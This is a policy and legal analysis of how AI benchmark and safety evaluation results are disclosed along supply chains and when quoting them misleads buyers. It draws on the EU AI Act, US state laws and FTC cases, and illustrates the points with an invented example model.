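Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and the kinds of input it accepts. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that scores were also low on downstream impact, which covers disclosure of a model's effects in use. It adds that when vendors share little about how they built a model, buyers must rely more on their own tests during integration and on monitoring afterwards.

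In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest. This is consistent with business customers asking questions and getting answers, but there were only four such companies, and the gap was widest on how they built their models. The index notes that one of its researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

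The index covers far more than evaluation, so Reuel and colleagues' audit is more relevant here. It shows which test conditions go unreported. The output limit was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the results from agent tests included a record of the evaluation plan and its limits, although agentic scores are the most sensitive to the set-up.

The audit also found that the median benchmark had 3 of its 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%), but this is weak evidence of how well makers had documented their benchmarks. Software had generated cards from published papers and data pages for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For GPT-5, benchmarks with such a card had 93% of their fields filled in on average, and the rest had 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because the software had not yet covered most benchmarks.

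### A one-page disclosure for Model M

The developer of M could meet the sufficiency test with the page below. M is invented, and so are the entries added to the original example. The developer would give the entries marked "core" to everyone who receives the score, and the rest to anyone who asks.

| Field | M's entry | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Solved 82% of 500 programming tasks (410), plus or minus 3.4 points | Core |
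| Work tested | Repairing faults in existing software | Core |
| Not tested | Any other work, such as reading documents or deciding cases | Core |
| Version | Release of 1 December 2026, the same as on sale | Core |
| Settings | Highest reasoning effort, command-line tools, no internet, developer's own scaffold, one attempt per task | Core |
| Result at default settings | 77% (385 of 500), plus or minus 3.7 points | Core |
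| Selection | Best of ten versions on this benchmark, not re-run on new tasks | Core |
| Tester | The developer, on its own endpoint, 24 November 2026. No outside check | Core |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 12 of 200 (6%) without the developer's filter, 1 of 200 (0.5%) with it. The lower rate applies only where that filter is running | Core |
| Recipients and corrections | Hosts on 27 November, public on 1 December. Link to the changelog | Core |
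| Re-run package | Task set version, prompts, temperature, output limit, scaffold code, grader | On request |
| Task-by-task results | Pass or fail for each of the 500 tasks | On request |
| Unreported runs | Scores of the other nine versions | On request |

With this page, the integrator could tell in a few minutes whether the result applies to its own use. The version matches, but the settings differ because the host runs M more cheaply than the developer did, and the work tested is entirely different from the integrator's. The integrator would also see that 82% was the best result among ten versions, and could allow for luck having raised it by up to about three points.

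The page would also make the result harder to misreport. The host would see that its own settings differ before it put 82% beside its endpoint. The integrator's marketing writer would have to delete the words "programming tasks" from the same line to get "82% accurate." The result and the kind of work share a line so that someone who copies only the first row also copies what the number measures.

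A careless or determined seller could still shorten the sentence, and the insurer would never see the disclosure if the host or the integrator withheld it. Each company should therefore pass the disclosure on with the product, adding to it without removing anything. The host would add the 75% that the integrator measured on the host's endpoint, with the settings and date, and state whether the filter is running. The integrator would add a line for accuracy on insurance claims, which matters most to the insurer. If the integrator had no result to report, the line would read "not tested", so the insurer would know this before signing.

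### Cost, unread pages and empty fields

Small developers have reason to worry about the time and money disclosure takes. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that documentation requires both roughly in proportion to its length, and that it can delay a release. Each new model version also makes the old page out of date. But M's developer knew almost every core entry when the run finished. The main exception is the result at default settings, which needs a second run. A developer that can't afford one could write "not tested".

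Software can do some of the work, since Batzner and colleagues provide converters that turn logs from three common testing programs into their format. They estimate that repeating the tests already in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a developer that shares full results saves others money. Industry representatives told NIST that a standard format would reduce effort for both writers and readers. They have an interest in one agreed format but would also bear its cost.

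Buyers won't read long documents. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical details. An insurer's purchasing team is unlikely to have more time. This is a reason to keep the core of the disclosure to one page, write it in ordinary words, and leave out the prompts and the temperature setting.

Empty or meaningless entries are harder to prevent. M's developer could write "standard settings" and "industry benchmark" and claim a complete form. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so their website gives no grades. Each entry should contain something a stranger could check, such as a number, a date or a named version. "Not tested" should always be an acceptable answer, because a developer that must fill every box has a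 reason to write meaningless entries. A host could then occasionally re-run an evaluation to check whether the entries were true.

### A short core, with detail on request

These objections support a short mandatory core, with the rest available on request. Every recipient needs the core to judge whether the results apply to its own use, while the re-run package is for the few that can run tests themselves. A host could require the core before listing a model, and a benchmark's owner could require it before anyone quotes a score, in addition to any legal form that applies, such as the EU's Model Documentation Form.

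Requesting more detail has worked when developers cooperated. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that, when the researchers asked, developers disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public. A year later, only 30% of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Voluntary cooperation is therefore unreliable, and a contract should give the integrator a right to the re-run package and a deadline for receiving it. As a paying customer, the integrator can negotiate these terms more easily than a university can.

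There is little evidence that buyers use such documents. Buyers' questionnaires already ask for evaluation results, and Smith reports that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to choose AI products. NIST lists procurers among the intended readers of its February statistical guidance. This suggests that buyers want scores, but not necessarily the conditions behind them. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed about Evaluation Cards mostly liked them, and one thought the time saved was "huge". But the researchers found all 12 through their own contacts, and none had a role described as purchasing.

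Researchers could test this directly and cheaply. They could show one group of insurance buyers the original brochure and another group the brochure with M's core page attached, then ask each group how many of 100 claims they expect the tool to judge correctly. If both groups answered about 82, the page would have failed, however complete it was.

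## What the law requires developers and intermediaries to pass on

Most of the one-page disclosure from M's developer would be voluntary. Several laws require developers to inform the companies that build on their models, but few of these laws mention evaluation results. Those that do usually either require disclosure to a regulator or the public, or apply only to certain uses.

### Two sets of documents under the EU AI Act

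The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a company that places such a model on the EU market to prepare two sets of documents.

The EU AI Act calls for two sets of documentation on general-purpose AI models. The set for regulators describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes "the results of its evaluation". The developer hands it over only if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. The set for integrators must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items listed in an annex.

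The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, its release date and licence, its architecture and number of parameters, its maximum input and output sizes, and the origin of its training and test data. It doesn't include evaluation results, so M's integrator could learn where the test data came from without learning how M performed on the tests.

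The law is unclear about which developers must include evaluation results in the regulators' file. The relevant annex, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)*, mentions these results only in a section on models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones. But the article itself mentions them for every general-purpose model. The better reading is that all developers of general-purpose models must include their results, and that developers of the most advanced models must also explain their metrics and how they looked for limitations.

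Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, provide a Model Documentation Form with boxes that show who receives each item. These are some of them:

| Item on the form | AI Office | Integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, release date, intended uses | Yes | Yes |
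| Largest input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Any extra material on offer, such as evaluation code | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that a copy or endpoint is the genuine model | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results | No field | No field |

The form covers only what the Act requires of every developer. The Code covers the extra documents for systemic-risk models in a separate chapter on safety. Integrators could also use two of the items that go only to regulators. Evidence of authenticity would help them check whether a host is serving the real M, and an insurer would want to know what the developer did about bias.

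Only integrators have a right to these documents. A host that only serves M, or a reseller that only sells access to it, isn't building M into its own system, so the developer owes it nothing under this article. Neither company has to forward anything to its customers, and the insurer has no claim on the developer. The integrator doesn't appear to need a contract with the developer to have this right, so it can ask for the documents even though it bought access through the host.

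Integrators that use open-weight models may have no such right. The Act exempts developers from preparing either set of documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

### Asking for the missing results

A developer that signs the Code agrees to give integrators, on request, the additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own products and to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but may protect its trade secrets. It must also publish contact details for these requests. A developer that hasn't signed must still satisfy the Commission that it complies with the Act, but it hasn't committed to the 14-day deadline.

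Whether evaluation results count as necessary depends on the product. M's integrator has a good case for asking what score M gets at default settings and which filter was running when the developer measured the 0.5% rate of harmful answers, because it can't judge M's limits without knowing. It has a weaker case for asking for the pass-or-fail list on the 500 programming tasks, because nobody needs programming results to build an insurance tool. That is also a good reason for the integrator to take the 82% figure out of its brochure.

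Signatories must update their documentation when a model changes and keep old versions for ten years after release. If the form had a field for evaluation results, signatories would have to keep both the original and the corrected score whenever they revised one.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. A developer that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

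An integrator that gets no answer can complain to the Commission using the form described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). It must show that it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. According to Mondaq, a complaint doesn't settle whether the developer broke the law, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

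Resellers and deployers can't use the Commission's complaint channel. An integrator can't use it against a host that serves a weaker version of M, because it covers only breaches by the company that provides the model. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones through this channel, and a small integrator may hesitate to report a supplier that could guess who had complained.

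The AI Office's first requests for information concerned other duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 September it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Mondaq describes one group of requests about safety, including independent evaluations of models, and another to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither description mentions what developers give integrators. The Office had held its powers for only a few weeks, so these requests are weak evidence of its later priorities.

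### The accuracy figure for high-risk systems

The insurer would get the most from the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which are those used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring or as safety parts of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 15* both require the provider to state the system's expected accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for deployers. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also cover any known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

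These duties apply to the finished system. To meet them, an integrator would have to test its own tool on the kind of work the deployer will give it, rather than quote M's 82%.

The insurer in the example would probably not benefit, however, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. If the integrator sold a version of its tool for setting life insurance premiums, disclosing the accuracy figure would become compulsory, but only once the high-risk rules apply. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the same dates for the instructions to deployers.

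A reseller can acquire a provider's duties without building anything. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then has to help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

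The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, and the Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts. The agreement must specify the information the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't mention evaluation results, but a provider that must declare its system's accuracy has good grounds for asking its model supplier about performance.

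*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes information that suppliers could share for this purpose, including average performance, how much it varies between inputs, over time and between uses, what may make it worse, and how the supplier measured it. This is close to the core of M's one-page disclosure, but usefully adds variation over time. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the project.

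Schnurr also recommends passing information along existing contracts, so that M's developer would inform the host and the host would inform the integrator. Otherwise, the integrator would need an agreement with every supplier, including companies it has never dealt with. That quickly becomes impractical, especially for an AI agent that calls outside web services while it runs.

The chain works only if every company in it passes the information on. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely leaves open what a host must obtain from the developer, since it mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers. If the host never asked M's developer how M was tested, the integrator wouldn't get that information through its agreement with the host.

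### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on the subject, included a disclosure requirement that EU law lacks. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system's performance and what measures they had taken against discrimination. The state replaced the Act before these duties took effect.

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology used in consequential decisions about people, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Davis Polk (2026) describes it as "decidedly narrower" than the old law, omitting the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. Developers must document a system's intended uses, training data, known limits and instructions,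 but not how they evaluated it. A deployer might learn that a tool struggles with handwritten forms without learning how often it fails on typed ones.

The law could apply to the insurer's tool. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) lists insurance among the covered areas, and the tool uses personal data to recommend an outcome. But the law excludes fraud prevention, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. Whether it applies would therefore depend largely on how closely the insurer follows the tool's recommendations, and on whether refusing a claim counts as affecting a person's access to insurance or its terms.

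Mondaq describes developers as companies that "create, offer, license, or substantially modify" covered technology or its components. By that description, a reseller could count as a developer and have to supply documentation. EU law requires this of resellers only in special cases, such as rebranding.

Colorado changed its treatment of integrators while writing the detailed rules. Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft of 11 August 2026 extended obligations to "midstream developers", a label that fits the integrator in the example. The Colorado Department of Law received more than sixty comments and issued an interim draft on 6 October. In Mondaq's summary of that draft, "integrating developers" support the information chain, while the company that makes the decision keeps its obligations as deployer. The insurer would therefore remain responsible for notices to claimants and human review,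 even if another company ran the tool.

The Department adopted the rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes their requirements for notices, data correction and human review, but doesn't mention integrating developers. An integrator should check the adopted text before relying on October's wording. Whatever the final wording, an integrator can pass on only the information it has, and the law doesn't require M's developer to explain how it tested M.

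A lawsuit by xAI may delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask a federal court to block the law. If it does, the Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the request. Counting from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December. If it files that day, the court would have to rule by 18 December for enforcement to be possible on 1 January.

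### California, clinical software and federal purchasing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report with every new model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

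The law requires developers to publish evaluation results, which anyone can read, including a reseller's customers. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through, for example, a weapon or a cyberattack. So M's developer wouldn't have to publish a programming score or a figure for insurance claims. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Hosts and resellers have no duty to show the report to their customers.

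Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required certified health-record software to let users see information about any predictive tool that the software company supplies with it. This information includes the tool's intended use, its training data, and measures of its validity and fairness, with results from outside testing where they exist. Doctors can then look up how well the tool performed without relying on sales material given to their purchasing department.

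The rule places the duty on the company at the end of the chain, which has to get the figures from whoever built the tool. This is a useful template for insurance software, but in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation. Hospitals should check whether the removal is final before relying on the figures.

In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain certain documents from the seller, including the acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The instruction implements an executive order on ideological neutrality and isn't mainly about accuracy, but the cards usually contain evaluation results.

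Buying through a reseller complicates this because the agency's contract may be with a company that didn't write the card and has never seen the tests. The reseller can forward the card, but it can't explain which settings produced a score unless its agreement with the developer entitles it to ask. An agency that expects to have questions should therefore require the reseller to get answers from the developer by a deadline, like the 14-day one in the EU's Code.

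Voluntary commitments in the US have focused on developers' own safety practices. On 29 September 2026, six developers of advanced models signed a White House accord that calls for internal safety controls, independent external evaluation and board-level oversight. The description of the accord in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) does not mention sharing the evaluators' findings with customers.

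### The case for a mandate

The EU requires developers to record evaluation results and to give integrators information, but it doesn't clearly require that information to include the results.

The argument for closing the gap starts from EU law's existing aim that integrators should understand what a model can and can't do. Evaluation results are direct evidence of this, and developers already have them, but integrators often can't get them in a usable form. A duty to pass them on would therefore serve the law's aim at little extra cost. Someone could accept that aim and still dispute each of the other steps.

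Schnurr reasonably objects that integrators don't need the developer's results because they can test the finished system themselves. That test is better evidence of accuracy on insurance claims, but it works much less well for rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests succeed, an integrator would have to send about 600 without a single success, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 5%. If 200 integrators each did this, they would send 120,000 harmful requests, mostly to learn something the developer had already measured. Even with the developer's results, some would want to run a smaller check, because a host may have changed the filter. Testing by the integrator also wouldn't show that M's 82% was the best score among ten versions.

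Developers almost certainly have the results, at least in the EU, where the Act requires them to keep a file. But they may not have results for the conditions most useful to integrators, such as default settings. Sharing existing results costs much less than running new tests, and a mandate should specify which it requires.

Integrators can get only some of the results. The leading developers publish system cards of a hundred pages or more, so requiring them to publish scores would change little for their customers. The audit by Reuel and colleagues found that the missing information is mostly about test conditions. Large integrators can also negotiate for more. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for smaller integrators, smaller developers, and the details behind the scores.

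The EU's 14-day procedure might also make a mandate unnecessary. Regulators have been able to enforce the underlying duty only since August 2026, and developers may turn out to answer requests fully. Much depends on whether the Commission considers evaluation results necessary for a "good understanding" of a model. If it issued guidance to that effect, integrators who knew to ask would get most of what a mandate would give them.

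It's also uncertain how much a mandate would help, since an integrator could file M's disclosure unread and print "82% accurate" anyway. Having received the disclosure, the integrator would find it harder to claim that it didn't know what the figure measured, which matters under the laws against deceptive advertising. That would help, but less than an informed choice at the outset.

### Trade secrets, cost and gaming

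Schnurr notes that suppliers may regard performance information as sensitive because disclosing it could affect competition. This concern is reasonable in some cases, since many hosts sell their own models and could use a detailed record of M's failures to compete against it. But the conditions behind an advertised score seem unlikely to be a valuable secret. A developer that advertises that M solved 82% of 500 tasks loses little by adding that M ran at the highest effort setting.

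A mandate could therefore begin with advertised scores, requiring each to come with the same core details as M's 82%. For unadvertised results, Schnurr suggests sharing sensitive information under confidentiality agreements, or showing it to a regulator or a trusted third party that vouches for it. Article 25 doesn't currently provide for sending information to regulators instead of to the integrator, so that option would need at least official guidance. Security reasons for withholding details apply to tests of dangerous abilities, but seldom to programming scores.

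Schnurr is concerned that suppliers with many customers could receive so many broad or speculative requests that useful ones would take longer to answer. This is an argument against relying on requests alone. If M had 1,000 integrators and each sent a questionnaire that took an hour to answer, the developer would spend more than half a working year on them. With one standard page for each version of the model, the developer would answer most of the questions in advance and could reply individually to the rest.

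Regulators could do more to measure these costs. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of its rules' cost to businesses. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. As a business lobby, it has an interest in delay, but a cost estimate and a realistic start date would also improve a disclosure mandate.

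Duties that are too heavy could also reduce the choice of models. Schnurr warns that suppliers may keep their products out of high-risk uses if the obligations seem uncertain or excessive, and argues that suppliers should be free to do so. A developer could exclude hospitals and employers with one sentence in its terms of use. People would then lose uses of AI with high social value, such as in medical treatment, so a mandate should require a short, definite list of disclosures.

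The objection about gaming is that developers would tune their models to any benchmark named in law, making its score a worse measure of anything else each year. The law might also be slow to change. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after only five months, and legislatures usually take much longer to amend a statute. These are good reasons to keep the names of benchmarks out of the law, but not reasons against requiring developers to state the conditions of whichever tests they ran. The AI Act already tends toward this approach, since Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods without prescribing any.

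Developers could also get around a disclosure mandate by not running tests they expected to go badly. Requiring them to write "not tested" beside any important kind of work or harm they skipped would make these omissions visible, although it wouldn't stop them.

These objections are weaker against a narrow mandate than a broad one. A narrow mandate would require developers to send integrators the one-page core with each version of a model, but only for the scores they advertise. It wouldn't require new tests, specific benchmarks or the release of test questions.

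The EU might be able to do this without a new law. Article 53 allows the Commission to amend the list of what integrators receive "in light of evolving technological developments", and one added item could cover advertised results and their conditions. Opponents could argue that this would be a change of policy, not a technical update, because legislators included evaluation results in what regulators receive but left them off the integrators' list. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could point to integrators whose requests under the Code had gone unanswered, so integrators have a good reason to use the complaint channel.

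Amending the list wouldn't create duties for intermediaries, because the list covers only what the model's developer gives to integrators. It couldn't make the host publish the 75% that M scored on its endpoint, or make a reseller forward the page to its customers. Those duties would need a change to the Act. Without one, the integrator would have to write them into its contract with the host, and the insurer into its contract with the integrator.

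## Who is responsible when a figure misleads

Few disclosure laws require a developer to pass on its test results. But much older rules restrict what any company may claim when it sells something, and those rules apply to AI products even where no AI statute does.

A presentation of a figure is misleading if it is likely to give a reasonable recipient a false belief that matters to their decision. A company can therefore mislead without meaning to, even with a number it copied correctly. Whether a presentation misleads also depends on the audience, since engineers who know M's benchmark would understand "82%" as a programming score, but an insurer reading about claims software would not.

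### Four forms of misleading presentation

A **false** figure was never true. OpenAI's livestream chart giving GPT-5 a deception rate of 50.0% is an example.

An **incomplete** figure is true, but the seller has left out a condition that would change the recipient's decision. Grok 3's 93.3% would be incomplete without the note about 64 attempts. Leaving out the temperature setting probably wouldn't make it incomplete, since few buyers would choose differently if they knew the setting.

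An **outdated** figure was true when someone published it, but the model, the endpoint, the safeguards or the score itself has changed since.

A **borrowed** figure is accurate for the developer's model but not for the product being sold. An example is Meta's leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download.

The statements about Model M fall under these forms as follows:

| Statement | Form | Reason |
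|---|---|---|
| Developer: M solved 82% of 500 programming tasks | Incomplete | M was the best of ten versions, and the developer didn't mention it |
| The same statement, if the grader wrongly passed 20 solutions | False | The correct score was always 78% |
| Developer: 0.5% of harmful requests succeed with the filter on | Not misleading, if the developer gives the number of requests | The main condition is in the sentence |
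| Host: "the developer reports 82%", after the correction | Outdated | The developer now reports 78% |
| Host: 82% beside its own cheaper endpoint | Borrowed | The endpoint scored 75% |
| Host: 0.5% beside an endpoint without the filter | Borrowed | The rate there is 6% |
| Integrator: the claims tool is "82% accurate" | Borrowed | The score belongs to M, on a different kind of work |

The brochure also omits the words "programming tasks", but adding them would make its figure irrelevant, whereas adding a missing condition repairs an incomplete figure. The integrator needs to have its own tool tested or leave the figure out.

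### The FTC's tests for deception and evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) gave three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was in fact misled.
2. It would mislead someone acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
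3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a choice about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

The integrator's brochure probably meets all three. An insurer would naturally take "82% accurate" to refer to insurance claims, and the integrator wouldn't escape liability just because a careful reader might ask what the 82% measured. If reasonable people could take a statement in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers aren't liable for foolish readings, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

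The FTC judges an advertisement as a whole. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable readers may look only at the headline. Fine print or a routine disclaimer may not correct it either. A seller can break the law by misleading a buyer at first contact, even if the buyer later learns the truth. The integrator therefore couldn't safely print "82% accurate" in the brochure and save M's one-page disclosure for the contract.

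Nobody has measured the tool's accuracy on claims, so nobody can prove that "82%" is false. The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation still applies, because it requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it (FTC, 1984). A company without one breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. An advertiser that cites evidence, as in "tests prove", must have at least the evidence it cites.

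When an advertisement doesn't indicate a level of evidence, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. For the claims tool, these factors favor testing on real insurance claims. A false figure could lead an insurer to refuse payments it owes, and checking the tool against several hundred closed claims would cost little by comparison.

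If the integrator ran that test after printing the brochure and the tool scored 82%, the integrator would still have broken the rule. However, the FTC says it is often inappropriate to bring a case when later evidence proves the claim true.

Buyers can't sue under Section 5 themselves. The FTC chooses its cases, and it would be more likely to act for many small businesses than for one large insurer with its own lawyers.

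### Workado: an accuracy claim beyond the training data

Workado sells a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. The company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for its accuracy claim. The FTC alleged that the model's training suited it only to academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. In testing, the model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI. Like the integrator, Workado quoted a percentage for work its model had not been trained to do.

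Workado settled, and the proposed order barred it from making claims about how well its detection products work without evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado also had to keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and describe its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. The timeliness requirement helps guard against outdated figures, since a good test of last year's model may not support a claim about this year's.

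The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. The proposed order was to last 20 years, with exceptions. Because the case settled, no court tested the allegations. But in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) cites the case among recent actions consistent with decades of FTC practice.

The FTC's order doesn't specify how many texts Workado must test or who should test them. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and predicts that it will require information about a model's training and testing. A company that repeats a developer's score without the test conditions would have little evidence to give an investigator.

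### Pieces Technologies: an undefined error rate

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a wrong or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time so they could use the software.

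The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) describes metrics from the company Pieces as "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive, but doesn't give the rate that investigators thought correct. Pieces denied wrongdoing. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had stated its rate accurately, using an independently developed scheme for grading errors by severity, and that no industry-wide scheme existed.

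Both sides could be partly right, because the rate depends on definitions. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each containing 20 statements. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about one every 200 days, while one per 100,000 statements would mean one every 10 days. The rate also depends on which errors the company considers severe.

A tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains one.

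According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its generative AI, the settlement requires it either to explain what the measure means and how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also disclose known limitations and possible misuses of its products. If the settlement had applied to the integrator, the requirement to explain the metric would have been enough to show that "82% accurate" was a programming score.

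Pieces paid no financial penalty. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the company's duties run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state. Pieces said that the Attorney General could lift those duties on request as early as one year after they took effect. *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* (Dallas Innovates) reports that Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and uses Pieces' note-taking technology in a new product.

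Texas believes its deceptive-practices law lets it act over old or obscure statements without showing that they reached any consumer or that anyone relied on them, according to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026). On that reading, a forgotten catalogue page with M's old score could be enough for the state to act. A company that sells in Texas therefore has a good reason to look for its own outdated figures.

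### Rytr and Cox: giving others the means to deceive

Section 5 can also apply to a company that never speaks to the final customer. Under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The doctrine's scope matters to M's developer, whose score appeared in someone else's brochure.

The FTC used the doctrine against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, over a tool for writing customer reviews rather than an accuracy claim. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* summarises the FTC's allegations that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's likely only use was to produce fake ones. Rytr settled in December 2024 and agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented.

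The FTC reversed itself a year later, on 22 December 2025, in what Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes as its first action to implement the White House's AI Action Plan. Rytr consented, and its order no longer has any force. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that the original complaint had not alleged a violation at all. They listed three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

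- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and the sellers use it on consumers.
- A company provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- A company knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use what it supplies to break the law.

Rytr fitted none of them because its customers wrote the reviews, the tool had legitimate uses, and the complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any fake review that had been published.

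M's developer would probably not be liable, for the same reason. An evaluation result has obvious honest uses, and the developer has no reason to expect this integrator to apply a programming score to insurance claims. That would change if the developer gave its partners a slide reading "82% accurate", or if it saw the brochure and kept supplying the integrator with sales material.

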